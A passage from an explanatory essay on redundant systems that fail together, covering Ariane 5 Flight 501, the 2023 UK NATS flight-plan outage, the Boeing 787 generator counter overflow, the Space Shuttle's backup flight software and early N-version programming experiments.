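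He thought it significant that the example contract was itself wrong. In the version he read, it checked a number that was already an integer, so the overflow would have happened before the check. It also set no lower limit, although a large enough negative number would overflow too. The first criticism applies only to the web version, because the printed article has the correct number type, but both versions lack a lower limit. He also argued that automatic checks would not have helped during testing, because nobody tested the software with Ariane 5's trajectory, and such a test would have revealed the problem without any contracts.

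Jézéquel replied that the article was much less ambitious than Garlington supposed. Jézéquel also said, in a newsgroup post that Garlington quotes, that programmers can design by contract in any language. That makes the proposal easier to accept, but designing by contract would not supply the missing trajectory data.

*The Ariane 5 Failure*, an online guide to the accident and the debate, gives the best defence of the idea. If a language forces programmers to deal with every possible exception, they can ignore one only by writing an instruction to do nothing, which safety inspectors can look for. This would have made the decision about BH easier to find. But the programmers had already examined BH and had a reason for leaving it unprotected, and an inspector with only Ariane 4's figures would have agreed with them. The guide describes Le Lann's case as compelling.

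Under all three diagnoses, someone needed to compare the limit on BH with Ariane 5's trajectory, and nobody did. Le Lann gives the most convincing account of when this should have happened, because the agreement to omit the trajectory made the comparison harder for everyone who came later. The Board identified a feasible test that would have revealed the error, so its account of how the project could still have caught it is the most convincing.

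### Would a separately written second unit have saved the flight?

If the programme had followed Le Lann's advice and a second team had written its own software for the backup unit, that unit would have needed to keep working for only 10.3 seconds after the first overflow to save the flight. The alignment function would then have ended.

A second team's software might well have failed in the same way. Both teams would have received a specification without Ariane 5's trajectory, and both would have had to keep the alignment function running after lift-off and shut the unit down after any exception. The second team would also have known Ariane 4's record, and could easily have concluded that BH would stay well within its range. The partners who had agreed to leave BH unprotected might have overseen the second team too and given it the same advice. Le Lann's own diagnosis supports this view,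 because if the decisive faults were in the requirements, both teams would have inherited them. Garlington similarly warned that even if someone other than the programmer wrote a contract, both people could make the same mistake.

A later Ariane 5 flight shows that one wrong input can defeat two units that share it. According to ESA's *Action plan approved for next Ariane 5 launches* (2018), a rocket left its planned trajectory in January 2018 because both inertial units had received the same incorrect value. The mission needed them aligned to an azimuth, or compass direction, of 70 degrees, but they received 90 degrees, the usual value for flights to geostationary transfer orbit. Two units of different design would have made the same error unless one of them checked the value.

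However, the shared specification alone could not have caused the overflow on Flight 501. The overflow also depended on the programmers' decisions to convert BH to a 16-bit integer and leave that conversion unprotected. They had protected four other variables, so a second team could well have protected BH too. With a faster processor, that team might have protected all seven at-risk variables and still met the workload target.

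The second team might also have allowed BH a larger range. When the alignment function ended, BH would have been about 35 per cent above the limit if it grew in proportion to the time since lift-off, or about 83 per cent above if it grew with the square of that time. One extra bit would have covered both cases, because it doubles the range of an integer. The team could also have doubled the range within 16 bits by making each step of the integer represent twice as large a change in BH, though this would have lost some precision.

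Whether a second team would have avoided the error therefore depends largely on who chose the 16-bit format, and the published accounts conflict. Jézéquel and Meyer wrote that an obscure part of a mission document required BH to fit into 16 bits. If that document bound both teams, they would probably have shared the limit. Le Lann wrote that the specification should have stated the size but did not, which would have left each team to choose its own. Garlington thought that Jézéquel and Meyer had misread the Board, which had mentioned only a poorly documented reason for leaving the variable unprotected. He also guessed that the unit converted BH to send it over a 16-bit databus. If he was right, a second team would also have had to use 16 bits, but could still have chosen a different scale or added protection.

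In the earlier formula for two units, the software term falls from q to qr, where r is the probability that the second unit also stops when the first meets the triggering conditions. For identical units r is practically 1, and for separately written ones it could be anywhere from 0 to 1. Nobody can calculate r for Flight 501, though experiments with separately written programs give some idea of how often their errors coincide. A separately written second unit would have had a fair chance of continuing to run, because the overflow depended on details that programmers often decide for themselves. But the ground test that the Board described would surely have cost less than a second design.

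### What changed before Flight 502

Five of the Board's fourteen recommendations bear most directly on the decisions that let the error through. The table lists them with the corrections that ESA announced in July 1996 and those that de Dalmau and Gigou reported in early 1997.

| | What the Board recommended | What the programme did or announced |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | Switch off the alignment function immediately after lift-off, and run no software in flight unless the flight needs it | Engineers switched the function off in flight |
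| R3 | Never let a sensor stop sending the best data it has | Engineers changed the software so that an exception no longer stops the processor |
| R5 | Review all flight software, identify its unstated assumptions about values, and verify the range of each variable | ESA announced a critical review of all software, including the software inside equipment |
| R8 | Reconsider which components are critical, taking software failures into account | ESA announced a review of how the launcher handles double failures |
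| R10 | Include trajectory data in specifications and test requirements | ESA announced tests of the unit's electronics with real trajectories |

R1 alone would have saved Flight 501, but it would not have addressed errors in software that the flight needs. R5 and R10 are more general, because they would help engineers find other limits that Ariane 4 had never reached. R8 comes closest to Le Lann's concern. In it, the Board specifically mentioned single point failures, which are single faults that can bring down the whole system, such as the error in the inertial reference software.

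The programme turned the recommendations into a plan of more than 40 actions. De Dalmau and Gigou admitted that engineers had treated each piece of equipment as a whole and had not studied the software inside it in the same detail. The engineers had not known enough about how that software affected programs elsewhere in the rocket. The programme therefore created the role of Software Architect and gave it to the industrial architect, which began taking part in reviews of every component containing software. ESA also promised to overlap successive tests so that one level of testing would no longer rely entirely on another.

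ESA's *Ariane 502 launch campaign* (March 1997) reported that engineers had modified the electrical systems and software and were working to increase safety margins and let the rocket keep flying in a degraded state. The target launch date moved from 8 July to mid-September. ESA's announced measures did not include an inertial reference unit of a different design, and de Dalmau and Gigou wrote that the accident had not called the overall architecture into question. The programme aimed to make the shared software more reliable and more tolerant of errors, but a serious error in it could still affect both inertial reference units.

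Engineers can partly automate the range checks in R5. A static analysis tool examines a program without running it and calculates which values each variable could take for all permitted inputs. *Using Static Analysis in Space* (Lesens, 2010) cites what appears to be the closest published account for Ariane 5, a 1998 conference paper by Lacan, Monfort and colleagues on how the programme verified the reliability of its software. Static analysis can cover far more cases than testing can, but people still have to specify the permitted inputs. If they had entered Ariane 4's range of horizontal velocities, even a perfect tool would have passed the conversion of BH as safe.

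## Two later cases of identical backups: UK flight planning in 2023 and the Boeing 787's generators

On 28 August 2023, one of the busiest days of the year for UK aviation, a single flight plan stopped both the main computer system that processes flight plans and its backup. NATS, the company that controls flights over the UK, had put the two in separate rooms with separate power supplies, but both ran the same software. NATS had used the system, called FPRSA-R (Flight Plan Reception Suite Automated – Replacement), for almost five years without losing both installations.

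### One flight plan and two places called DVL

A flight plan describes a route mainly as a series of waypoints, which are named positions on the map. Airlines flying through European airspace send their plans to EUROCONTROL, which coordinates air traffic across the continent. EUROCONTROL adds more waypoints and forwards the plan to each country on the route, so NATS receives both the route as the airline filed it and a longer list of waypoints. FPRSA-R finds the part of the route in UK airspace and passes it to the system that supplies the controllers' screens.

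The plan that caused the failure was for a French Bee flight from Los Angeles to Paris, and it complied with international rules. The final investigation report by NATS traces what the software did with it:

1. In the longer list, it found the waypoints where the flight would enter and leave UK airspace, APSOV and SITET.
2. It looked for both in the filed route. APSOV was there, but SITET was not, because EUROCONTROL had added it.
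3. Airlines do not have to name the exit point, so the software tried the next waypoint on the longer list, ETRAT. That was missing too.
4. It then tried DVL, which stands for Deauville in France. Searching backwards from the end of the filed route, it found a DVL, but this one was Devils Lake in North Dakota.

The two places are about 4,000 nautical miles apart, and the aircraft was due over Devils Lake nearly six hours before it reached the UK. The exit point therefore came before the entry point, so the software had no UK section to extract. It raised a critical exception, the last resort when a program cannot continue safely.

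The next waypoint on the longer list was LGL, which was in the filed route. If Devils Lake had had a different code, the software would have tried LGL next and presumably processed the plan normally. The shared code was one of six conditions that, according to NATS, all had to hold for the failure to occur. Duplicate codes are common. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024) estimates that more than 3,000 waypoints worldwide share a code with another.

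The Ariane 5 project partners had left the decisive information out of the specification, but NATS's design document did describe how to deal with duplicate waypoints. The supplier, Frequentis Comsoft, missed that logic while writing the code. NATS had not turned every step in the document into a formal requirement. It tested the system mainly by checking its output on large numbers of real and simulated flight plans, and none of those plans had this combination of features.

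### What five years of success had tested

NATS pointed out that FPRSA-R had processed more than 15 million flight plans without encountering this problem. In June 2024 a NATS engineer ran the same plan through the original 2018 software, which set it aside for a person to deal with and continued processing the rest. The 2018 version had the same faulty search, but a separate check treated an exit before an entry as an error. Frequentis Comsoft rewrote this part of the software in 2021 to prepare for new routing rules in airspace controlled from Prestwick in Scotland, and the new version lacked the check.

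This makes the record of 15 million plans weaker evidence, because some of them went through software that could handle the problem. It also undermines the preliminary report's argument that nobody could have filed such a plan before, since the two systems had never both failed (NATS, 2023). Between 2018 and 2021, staff would have corrected such a plan by hand, as they already did with a small number of others. NATS maintains that no such plan reached the earlier versions, but does not explain how it knows.

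Ariane 5 flew old software on a new trajectory, while NATS used changed software to handle much the same flights as before. In both cases, part of the record that made the system seem reliable came from a different combination of software and conditions than the one that failed.

### Why the system stopped and the backup followed

Controllers rely on flight data to keep aircraft apart, so NATS wanted FPRSA-R to stop rather than send them a route that might be wrong. After a critical exception, the system disconnects itself and enters maintenance mode, which sets off an alarm and brings in an engineer.

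Skipping the one bad plan would have been less drastic, and NATS gave the panel two reasons the software did not do so. The software could not determine whether the fault affected one plan or many. The exception also interrupted the checks that would have removed the plan from the queue and sent it to a person. Frequentis Comsoft added that the system must not lose messages, because later ones often amend earlier ones and may make no sense without them.

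When the main system stopped, the backup took over at once and received the same plan. It ran the same search, raised the same exception and stopped as well. The Civil Aviation Authority panel puts the time from the plan's arrival to the backup's failure at approximately 20 seconds, and NATS puts it at less than 20. The gap between the two failures must have been shorter, but neither report gives it.

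The two inertial reference units on Flight 501 were already measuring the same motion when they overflowed, and nothing passed from one to the other. The NATS backup, by contrast, received the bad flight plan only because it took over the main system's work. A simple rule could therefore have kept the backup running, such as never giving it the message that had just stopped the main system. Frequentis Comsoft agreed, with hindsight, that the design should have prevented this.

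Both companies told the panel that the backup was mainly meant to handle hardware failures and broken connections to other systems. The separate rooms, power supplies and data feeds suit that purpose well. A fire or power cut in one equipment room would have left the other system running, but both data feeds delivered the same flight plan.

### Six hours of recovery

The bad plan was still at the front of the queue in the message switch that feeds FPRSA-R. The switch removes a message only after FPRSA-R acknowledges it, and FPRSA-R stopped each time before acknowledging the plan. Whenever engineers restored the connection, the switch sent the plan again and FPRSA-R went back into maintenance mode.

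Staff had set the switch to hold back messages, but it held back only new ones. Because they thought nothing was reaching FPRSA-R, they ruled out a single bad flight plan and looked for more complicated faults inside the system. The table combines the timelines from NATS and the panel.

| Local time | Event | Limit on flights per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 08:32 | The plan arrives and both systems stop | None |
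| 08:59 | Engineers first try restarting the software | None |
| 11:00 | Flight restrictions begin | 360 |
| 11:53 | Engineers start a series of full hardware restarts | 360 |
| 12:30 | NATS tightens the restrictions | 60 |
| 12:39 | NATS consults the supplier | 60 |
| 12:58 | The supplier has the waiting messages moved, which isolates the bad plan | 60 |
| 13:00 | NATS tightens the restrictions again | 30 |
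| 14:27 | Automatic processing resumes | 30 |
| 15:24 | NATS begins to ease the restrictions | Rising |
| 18:03 | The last restrictions end | None |

Automatic processing was therefore down for 5 hours and 55 minutes, and restrictions ended nine and a half hours after the failure. Frequentis Comsoft estimated that it found the solution within 30 minutes of being asked. A weakness in the redundancy also contributed to a 26-minute delay in the restart. Only one of the two servers held the password database, and engineers had started the other one first, so it could not verify a correct password.

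NATS had two fallbacks that did not depend on FPRSA-R. The system behind the controllers' screens always holds the next four hours of flight data, and staff can type flight plans into it directly. According to the Civil Aviation Authority panel, staff can enter about 60 plans an hour, while FPRSA-R typically handles 700 to 800 in a busy hour. The stored data becomes less accurate as flights change their routes, heights and times, and staff have to type in those changes too. NATS therefore had to restrict flights well before the four hours ran out at 12:32.

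The fallbacks kept the airspace safe but could not keep traffic moving normally. Neither NATS nor the panel found any safety incident that resulted from the failure. That day, 5,592 flights operated in UK airspace, about three-quarters of the 7,536 NATS had forecast. The regulator estimated that the failure affected more than 700,000 passengers. About 300,000 of them had flights cancelled, and another 95,000 had delays of more than three hours. The panel put the total cost at £75 million to £100 million.

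NATS calculated that it would need about 200 extra people through the busiest seven months of each year for staff to match 80 per cent of the automatic system's capacity. This would cost £10.75 million a year, and NATS thought so much typing would introduce an unacceptable number of errors. The panel accepted that this was not worth doing.

### Setting the message aside or writing a second program

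The panel concluded that "the system design should have provided better mitigation", such as quarantining, against data that could stop FPRSA-R. It also criticised the lack of software diversity and recommended that NATS review its policy. NATS uses diverse software for its most safety-critical systems, including radio and radar, but said the cost of developing, integrating and checking it was the main obstacle to using it elsewhere. Neither NATS nor Frequentis Comsoft knew of any air traffic provider that used diverse software to process flight plans.

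For this failure, quarantine looks like the better remedy. A fault might affect many plans, which is a good reason to limit quarantine but not to reject it. The system could set aside the first plan that causes an exception and stop only if others soon do the same. Staff would have to handle any later messages about the quarantined flight by hand, but that would be one flight among several hundred an hour. The 2018 software had already shown that the system could divert this plan without stopping. Even NATS wrote, a week after the failure, that it would clearly have been better to identify and remove the message, although it defended stopping the software when its data might be unreliable.

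NATS soon added filters to the message switch to catch similar plans. In September 2023 it installed a permanent fix that stops the search from going back past the point where the flight enters the UK.

A backup with different software might also have survived. If the backup had still been running the 2018 version, it would have diverted the plan and kept working, although it would have lacked the changes made for the new airspace in 2021. A separately written program would offer some protection against a wider range of errors but would cost much more. Quarantine works even against errors nobody has discovered yet, but only if a single message triggers the error and the fault makes the software stop or report a problem. If both systems had calculated the same plausible but wrong route, nothing would have prompted a quarantine.

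### Four generator controllers and one counter

Boeing found an error of that last kind in the 787 airliner. Each generator has a generator control unit, and the four main units serve the generators on the engines. In laboratory tests, a counter in the units' software overflowed after 248 days of continuous power, which put the unit into failsafe mode.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded with an airworthiness directive, a legally binding order to aircraft operators. In the directive, the FAA warned that if all four main units had been powered up at the same time, they would all enter failsafe mode together (Federal Register, 2015). The aircraft would then lose all alternating-current power, whatever the phase of flight, and the pilots could lose control. Failsafe mode presumably makes sense when one unit has a fault and the other three are working. Here, as on Ariane 5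 and at NATS, a protective response designed for one faulty unit could disable all of them.

The figure of 248 days suggests how the counter works. A signed 32-bit integer can count up to 2³¹ − 1, so it overflows at 2³¹ = 2,147,483,648. If the counter goes up by one every hundredth of a second, it reaches that number after

2,147,483,648 / 100 = 21,474,836.48 seconds,

and since a day has 86,400 seconds, this is

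21,474,836.48 / 86,400 ≈ 248.55 days.

The close match makes this explanation very plausible, but it is still an inference because the FAA did not publish the counter's unit or size. An unsigned 32-bit counter, which overflows at 2³², would take exactly the same time to overflow if it went up 200 times a second. A signed 32-bit counter in thousandths of a second is ruled out because it would have overflowed in less than 25 days.

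The directive required operators to switch off the aircraft's electrical power within seven days, unless they had done so recently, and to repeat this at least every 120 days. An operator who missed one power-down would reach 240 days, still about eight days short of the 248-day limit. Each power-down took about an hour of work and cost an estimated $85. The FAA considered the risk serious enough to skip the usual public consultation. It did not say how often a 787 went 248 days without losing power, and the directive mentions only the laboratory finding, not any failure in service.

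The Federal Aviation Administration's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2018) later replaced the earlier order with a lasting fix, giving operators 12 months from 20 November 2018 to install new software in all six generator control units. Two of the six presumably serve the generators on the auxiliary power unit, the small engine in the tail.

### Restarting the units at different times

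On Ariane 5 and at NATS, the trigger came from outside: the rocket's motion in one case and a flight plan in the other. In the generator control units, it comes from how long each unit has been running. If a unit starts at time s, its counter overflows at

s + 248.55 days.

Two units with identical software therefore fail together only if they started together. If an engineer restarts the four units a week apart, their counters will also overflow a week apart. When the first unit fails, three generators will still be working, and engineers will have a week to restart it and reset its counter.

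With staggered restarts, the units would fail at different times, but their failures would not be statistically independent. Anyone who knew when the first unit had failed and how far apart the restarts were could predict the other failures exactly. For redundancy to work, the failures only have to be far enough apart for someone to notice and act, and staggering the restarts achieves this without changing the software.

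The FAA's remedy instead keeps the counters in step. Switching off the whole aircraft resets them all at once, before any of them gets halfway to its limit. This is the better choice for a known error because no unit fails, whereas staggered restarts only turn one total loss of power into four partial ones. Staggering is more useful against an error nobody has found yet, since engineers do not need to know the limit in advance. However, it separates only failures that depend on running time. It would not help if the software failed on a particular calendar date or under an electrical load that all four units experienced.

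### Running the same program on different inputs

Designers can also vary the inputs the copies receive. The computer scientists Paul Ammann and John Knight developed this idea in *Data Diversity* (1988). Their method runs the same program on inputs that express the same problem in different ways. In one arrangement, several copies run at once, each on its own version of the input, and a voter compares the results. In the other, a single copy runs first, and if its answer fails a check, it runs again on a re-expressed input.

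Some re-expressions are exact. A program that calculates the distance between two points should give the same answer if both points move 100 metres east. Others are approximate, such as changing a sensor reading by less than its normal measurement error. Correct answers may then differ slightly, so the voter cannot require an exact match.

The method relies on the fact that many programs fail on only a small part of their possible inputs. Suppose a program fails on a range of values 10 units wide, and a second copy receives each value increased by 4. If the original value is equally likely to fall anywhere in that range, the second copy also fails in six cases out of ten. With an increase of 10 or more, the second copy fails only if the new value falls in another range that causes failure. In the earlier formula for two units, qr, r is the probability that the second unit fails along with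 the first. Although both units run the same code, r drops from 1 to 0.6 with the smaller increase, and to 0 with the larger one if there is no other such range.

Data diversity is therefore most promising against errors that depend on an exact value, a narrow range or an unlucky coincidence. It would have helped little on Flight 501, where every value of BH above the limit caused an overflow and BH was still rising. If BH grew in proportion to the time since lift-off, reducing it by 1 per cent in one unit would have kept that unit running for only about 0.3 seconds longer, and the rocket needed another 10.3 seconds.

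The NATS backup would have avoided the error if it had received the flight plan without the part of the route before UK airspace. That part has no bearing on the UK section, so the correct answer would have been the same. With Devils Lake gone, the search for DVL would have found nothing and moved on to LGL. But an engineer who thought of removing those waypoints would probably have seen the fault in the search and corrected it. Re-expressing the plan without this error in mind, for example by giving the aircraft's speed in different units, would have left both DVLs in place. The copies' inputs have to differ in the feature that triggers the error, and nobody knows which feature that is before a failure. People face the same problem when they give copies of one AI model differently worded prompts.

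For the generator control units, changing the electrical measurements would not help, because the counter does not depend on them. Starting each counter at a different number would work, with the same effect as restarting the units at different times.

Re-expressing the input can't expose some errors. If the program uses the wrong formula, the requirements are wrong, or the input itself is wrong, all the copies can produce the same wrong answer however the input is written. The azimuth supplied for the Ariane 5 flight of January 2018 was wrong, so the rocket would still have flown in the wrong direction if one of the two units had received it in radians.

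## A separately written backup: the Space Shuttle's fifth computer

NASA's Space Shuttle carried five identical IBM computers. During launch and landing, four of them ran the same primary flight software, written by IBM, while the fifth ran a backup program written by another contractor, Rockwell. If an error in the primary software disabled all four, the astronauts could press a button on their control sticks to transfer control to the fifth. No crew ever had to do this in flight. The backup delayed the Shuttle's first launch by two days.

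The Shuttle depended on its computers more than earlier spacecraft had. No mechanical linkage connected the pilots' controls to the control surfaces, so every command went through software.

### Which failures each layer covered

NASA wanted the Shuttle to keep working normally after one computer failed and to return safely after a second failure. In *The "Bug" Heard 'Round the World*, Garman (1981), deputy chief of NASA's spacecraft software division, explained that this took four computers because three would still be left to vote after the first failure.

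*Computers in Spaceflight* (Tomayko, 1988), a history written for NASA, describes how the four computers stayed in step. Each sent the others a short code whenever it accepted an input, delivered an output or changed tasks, and waited up to 4 milliseconds for their codes. They also compared a summary of their latest outputs about six times a second, and three mismatches in a row marked a computer as failed. The final vote took place at the hydraulic actuators, where the commands from three healthy computers physically overpowered those from a faulty one.

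Tomayko also cites reliability projections for aircraft with computerized controls. Three computers would lose the aircraft three times in a million flights, and four would lose it four times in a thousand million. These are almost exactly the results for computers that fail independently with probability p = 0.001 per flight:

3p² = 0.000003 and 4p³ = 0.000000004.

Four computers lose their majority only after three have failed, and there are four possible sets of three. The projections therefore seem to cover only random hardware failures, not errors in the shared software.

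The Shuttle's designers let only an astronaut switch off a computer that the system had flagged as failed, so that a shared software error could not make the system power down every computer. Ariane 5 lacked this precaution.

The fifth computer protected the Shuttle against errors in the primary software. NASA's original design had no backup of this kind. Chevers, in *Shuttle Avionics Software Development Trials, Tribulations, and Successes*, recounts that a review panel recommended one for the early landing tests because the synchronization was complicated and the pilots had no direct manual control. According to Humphrey and Price, in *Flight Software Fault Tolerance via the Backup Flight System*, NASA considered three options. It could add more protection inside the primary software, but the designers thought they had already done everything practical. It could have a second team write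 another full version, but that would cost too much and duplicate functions a backup did not need. NASA chose the third, a smaller program that could only get the Shuttle safely into orbit or back to the ground.

The astronauts switched to the backup manually because, as Tomayko explains, a software fault could have triggered an automatic switch by mistake. They could not switch back in flight, so they would normally stay with the primary if in doubt. But they had to decide quickly, since the backup could stay ready for only a short time after the primary stopped.

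### What the backup shared with the primary

The National Research Council's *An Assessment of Space Shuttle Flight Software Development Processes* (1993) called the two programs "essentially independent". Humphrey and Price described the backup's programmers as only "semi-isolated", which fits the details better.

| | Primary | Backup |
|---|---|---|
| Programmers | IBM | Rockwell, Draper Laboratory and Intermetrics |
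| Operating system | Urgent tasks interrupt others | Each task has a fixed time slot |
| Size at the first flights | More than 400,000 words of computer memory | Almost 100,000 words |
| Computer | IBM AP-101 | The same |
| Requirements | One specification | The same |
| Language and compiler | HAL/S, from Intermetrics | The same |
| Sensor data before a takeover | Requests the data itself | Reads what the primary requests |
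| Outside verification in 1993 | Intermetrics | Intermetrics |

A design error in the AP-101 could have stopped all five computers. The two programs' requirements were also linked more closely than the table suggests, because Rockwell, the backup's contractor, wrote the detailed requirements that IBM used for the primary. Chevers reports a test in which the two programs agreed closely and both were wrong. The mistake would not have had a major effect on the flight, but it showed the danger of reusing data from the primary's tests, which the backup's team did as a matter of policy to save money. The team then began checking more cases itself.

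The compiler, which translates the programmers' code into machine instructions, was another possible common cause. In June 1983, days before the seventh flight, an IBM employee found an error in the compiler's latest release. Programmers had already used that release on more than 200 flight modules and had to check them all. If Rockwell had compiled the backup with that release too, the same error could have introduced faults into both programs.

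The designers knew the sensor data was a weak point. They prevented the backup's software from passing any data to the primary. The backup compared the copies of the data it received from the primary computers and checked that the values were reasonable. It also ignored any data line on which the primary requested data at an unexpected time, in case the primary was failing.

### The launch attempt of 10 April 1981

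This last check stopped the first launch attempt. About 20 minutes before the scheduled lift-off, astronauts and technicians tried to start the backup, and it would not synchronize with the primary. According to Garman's account, the fault was in the primary, although everyone suspected the backup at first because the primary had been running for almost 30 hours without trouble.

When technicians switched on the first of the four computers, its software needed the current time to calculate a starting time for its repeating tasks, so that they would line up with the spacecraft's telemetry (the measurements it transmits). The four computers could not all read their own clocks, because tiny differences between the clocks might have led one computer to act a cycle before another. Instead, each used the start time of the next task in its queue, which was slightly in the future but identical in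 all four. The first computer to start should have had an empty queue, and in that case the software used the clock.

About two years before the launch, programmers had added a common subroutine to the start-up sequence. The subroutine contained a delay that put an entry in the queue, and the software used that entry as the current time. This did no harm at first because the entry was very close to the real time. A year later, programmers lengthened the delay slightly to fix an overload elsewhere. After that, each start-up had a 1 in 67 chance that the calculated starting time would appear to have already passed. When that happened, the operating system moved the task to a later cycle, so almost everything ran one cycle late.

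A few tasks did not depend on the calculation, including one that collected commands sent from Mission Control. That task ran on time, which put it one cycle ahead of everything else, so its data requests came at the wrong moment for the backup. The requests were on two of the four groups of data lines that served most of the flight control equipment, so the backup ignored both groups.

Engineers cleared the fault by switching the primary computers off and on again. They could not do this during Friday's launch attempt, because the computers were helping to manage a fully fuelled Shuttle on the pad, so they did it that night. The error could arise only at start-up, so once the computers had started with the correct timing, NASA could safely launch on the Sunday. An IBM analyst worked out the full cause about eight hours after lift-off.

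Testing had missed the error partly because it was rare. A laboratory would have needed about 200 full start-ups for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it, since the chance of missing it every time was (66/67)²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. Most simulations saved money by beginning from a stored state, and the delay was lengthened late in the test programme. Even a full start-up would have revealed the problem only in a laboratory with a fairly accurate model of the telemetry system. If the fault did appear, the next attempt would almost certainly work, so engineers could easily blame the laboratory equipment. Garman believed that this had happened about four months before the flight.

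### Errors between the two programs

Both Garman and Chevers considered the timing error harmless to the flight. With four primary computers and no backup, the Shuttle would probably have launched on time and nobody would have noticed the error. It mattered because a second program, which scheduled its work differently, had to follow the first one's timing.

That difference had already caused trouble. IBM's operating system let urgent tasks interrupt others, while Rockwell's gave each task a fixed slot. To let the backup follow the primary, IBM had to make the primary behave as if it also ran on a fixed schedule, and it did this during the last and most difficult stages of development. IBM did not convert every task, and one it left out was the task that later ran a cycle early. NASA's *Space Shuttle Avionics System* records a condition that the backup "should in no way degrade the reliability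 or performance of the primary system". Two programs that had to stay in step probably could not have met that condition fully.

Chevers was more favourable to the backup. He pointed out that it had detected a real error in the primary and would have corrected its own timing if the astronauts had needed it in flight. This is a fair defence of the backup's design, but NASA could not tell from the check that day whether the error was dangerous, and the countdown had to stop.

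A mistake in the interface between the two programs can also disable the backup without affecting the primary. *Space Shuttle Flight Software Potential Loss of Crew Errors* (Orr, 2015) describes a 1983 error in which the primary passed four guidance values to the backup in the wrong order. The primary would have flown correctly, but if the crew had switched to the backup during the climb to orbit, its guidance would have failed. Engineers found the error before it flew, in the first test that ran both programs together.

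### What an unused backup can show

The National Academies' *Statistical Software Engineering* (1996) reported that no crew had ever used the backup in flight, and Information Age reported that the four primary computers had never all failed on a mission. NASA also dropped a plan to try the backup in orbit, so its flight record can't settle whether it would have worked or whether it was unnecessary.

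A rough calculation shows how little we can infer from its never having been needed. Orr cites a NASA estimate for the first flight that puts the risk of a software error destroying the Shuttle during ascent, with the ejection seats also failing to save the crew, at 1 in 600. If every flight had needed the backup with that probability, the chance of completing all 135 flights without needing it would have been

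(599/600)¹³⁵ ≈ 0.80.

So even a backup that was well worth having would probably have gone unused.

Better evidence comes from a simulator session on 30 September 1981, when the crew of the second flight was practising an emergency landing in Spain after the failure of all three main engines. The third engine failed so soon after the second that the primary software re-entered a routine before finishing its setup. The program jumped to unrelated code and entered an endless loop, freezing all four computers that ran it. After ten seconds the crew switched to the backup, which took over successfully. The software used on the first flight had contained the same error.

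Orr, who had helped verify the primary software, describes seven errors that could have killed a crew and were on board for a flight or launch attempt. In his judgement, the backup would have worked in three cases, including this one. It would have failed in one because the error left the steering jets without propellant, which switching computers could not restore. The outcome in the other three would have depended on how quickly the crew recognized the problem or whether the Shuttle was still in a recoverable position. A backup that a person must engage is less useful when the primary software keeps running and gives plausible but wrong commands.

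### One program or two

The backup began as a temporary program of about 12,000 words for the landing tests. It grew roughly eightfold because an orbital flight also needed guidance and navigation. Humphrey and Price recalled that Rockwell started almost from scratch, two years behind the primary software, and had to keep up with constant changes to that software. Sixty engineers were still working on the backup in 1983. Tomayko put total spending on Shuttle software at about $200 million, ten times the first estimate, though the backup's share is unclear.

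A lot of this effort went into comparing results. Different laboratories sometimes used five or six versions of the same data, so engineers spent much of their time explaining differences that turned out to be minor. The backup and the primary also needed the same test equipment. Before the first flight, according to Orr, the development teams could run only one combined test of the backup and two primary computers at a time.

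Garman questioned the backup's effect on the whole system as well as its cost. In 1981 he wrote that people on the project still argued about whether it had made the system more reliable, although almost everyone on the primary side felt more comfortable with it. He later told Tomayko that by adding the backup NASA "probably did more damage to the system as a whole". He thought it had taken pressure off the primary's developers, because the crew's survival no longer depended on their software alone, and had forced compromises in their design.

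The earlier formula helps to set out the disagreement. Let q be the probability that the primary software fails on a flight, r the probability that the backup then fails to save the crew, and d the extra risk that the second program and its interface create. The backup reduces the risk of losing the crew by

q(1 − r) − d.

If Orr's seven cases were typical, r would be between 1/7 and 4/7. With the higher value, and with NASA's 1 in 600 as a rough stand-in for q, the backup was worthwhile if d was below about 1 in 1,400. By the 133rd mission, NASA's estimate of the software risk during ascent had fallen to 1 in 4,400, which lowers the threshold for d to about 1 in 10,000. Nobody measured d, so these figures can't settle whether the backup was worthwhile, but they show that a backup becomes less valuable as the primary improves.

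Engineers could instead spend the same effort on one program to try to reduce q directly. The primary's record gives this approach some support. IBM's verification team was separate from the programmers, treated all software it received as untested and used 35 per cent of the software budget. A report for the Institute for Security and Technology (2024) cites the Shuttle's "extraordinarily low level of software errors in flight" as evidence that unreliable software is not technically inevitable. After the loss of Challenger in 1986, engineers spent more than two years on new audits and tests, and found five of Orr's seven errors. After flights resumed, they found no other errors of this kind that had flown.

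But one of those five errors had been on board for at least 24 flights, despite earlier verification. More than half of the primary's modules also changed during the first 12 flights, and each change could introduce new errors. NASA had meant to remove the backup after the test flights but kept it because, as Humphrey and Price explain, newly reported errors were declining only gradually and more changes were coming. Le Lann would have accepted identical units only with a proof that their design was free of faults, and NASA had no such proof for the primary.

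NASA (2022) training material on shared software failures lists restarting the computer or sending up new software as possible responses during quiet periods. A crew climbing to orbit or re-entering the atmosphere would not have had time for either, so the case for a second program was strongest in those phases.

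## Do separately written programs fail separately?

The value of a second program depends largely on r, the probability that it fails when the first one does. The Shuttle's few dangerous errors give only a rough idea of r. In a laboratory, researchers can measure r by having many people each write their own version of a program and running all the versions on the same inputs.

### Voting among different programs

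The best-known experiments of this kind tested N-version programming. Several teams each write their own version of a program from the same specification, all the versions run at once, and a voter takes the majority output. Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis proposed the method in 1978 as a software counterpart to voting among identical computers. They hoped that if one version contained a mistake, the others would outvote it.

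How well this works depends on whether the versions fail independently. The method's "fundamental conjecture", as Avizienis called it, was that people working separately would be unlikely to make errors that coincide.

Advocates concluded from this that testers could run two versions against each other on huge numbers of inputs, without working out the right answers by hand. They also concluded that each version could be less reliable than a single program would need to be, because the vote would make up the difference. Someone even suggested buying the versions by mail order from hobbyist programmers.

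By the mid-1980s, pairs of separately written programs were controlling the slats and flaps of the Airbus A310 and railway signals around Gothenburg in Sweden. If the two programs disagreed, the A310 could safely disconnect the system and rely on backup procedures, and the railway could safely turn its signals red. A system that has to keep working despite a disagreement needs a correct majority, so it depends more heavily on the conjecture.

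### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes the first large experiment designed to test whether separately written programs fail independently. The task came from an aerospace company. Each program received the two-dimensional coordinates of up to 100 radar points and had to decide whether to launch a missile interceptor. It checked 15 geometric conditions, such as whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given radius, and combined the answers according to rules supplied with the input. This produced 241 yes-or-no results, and a mistake in any of them counted as a failure.

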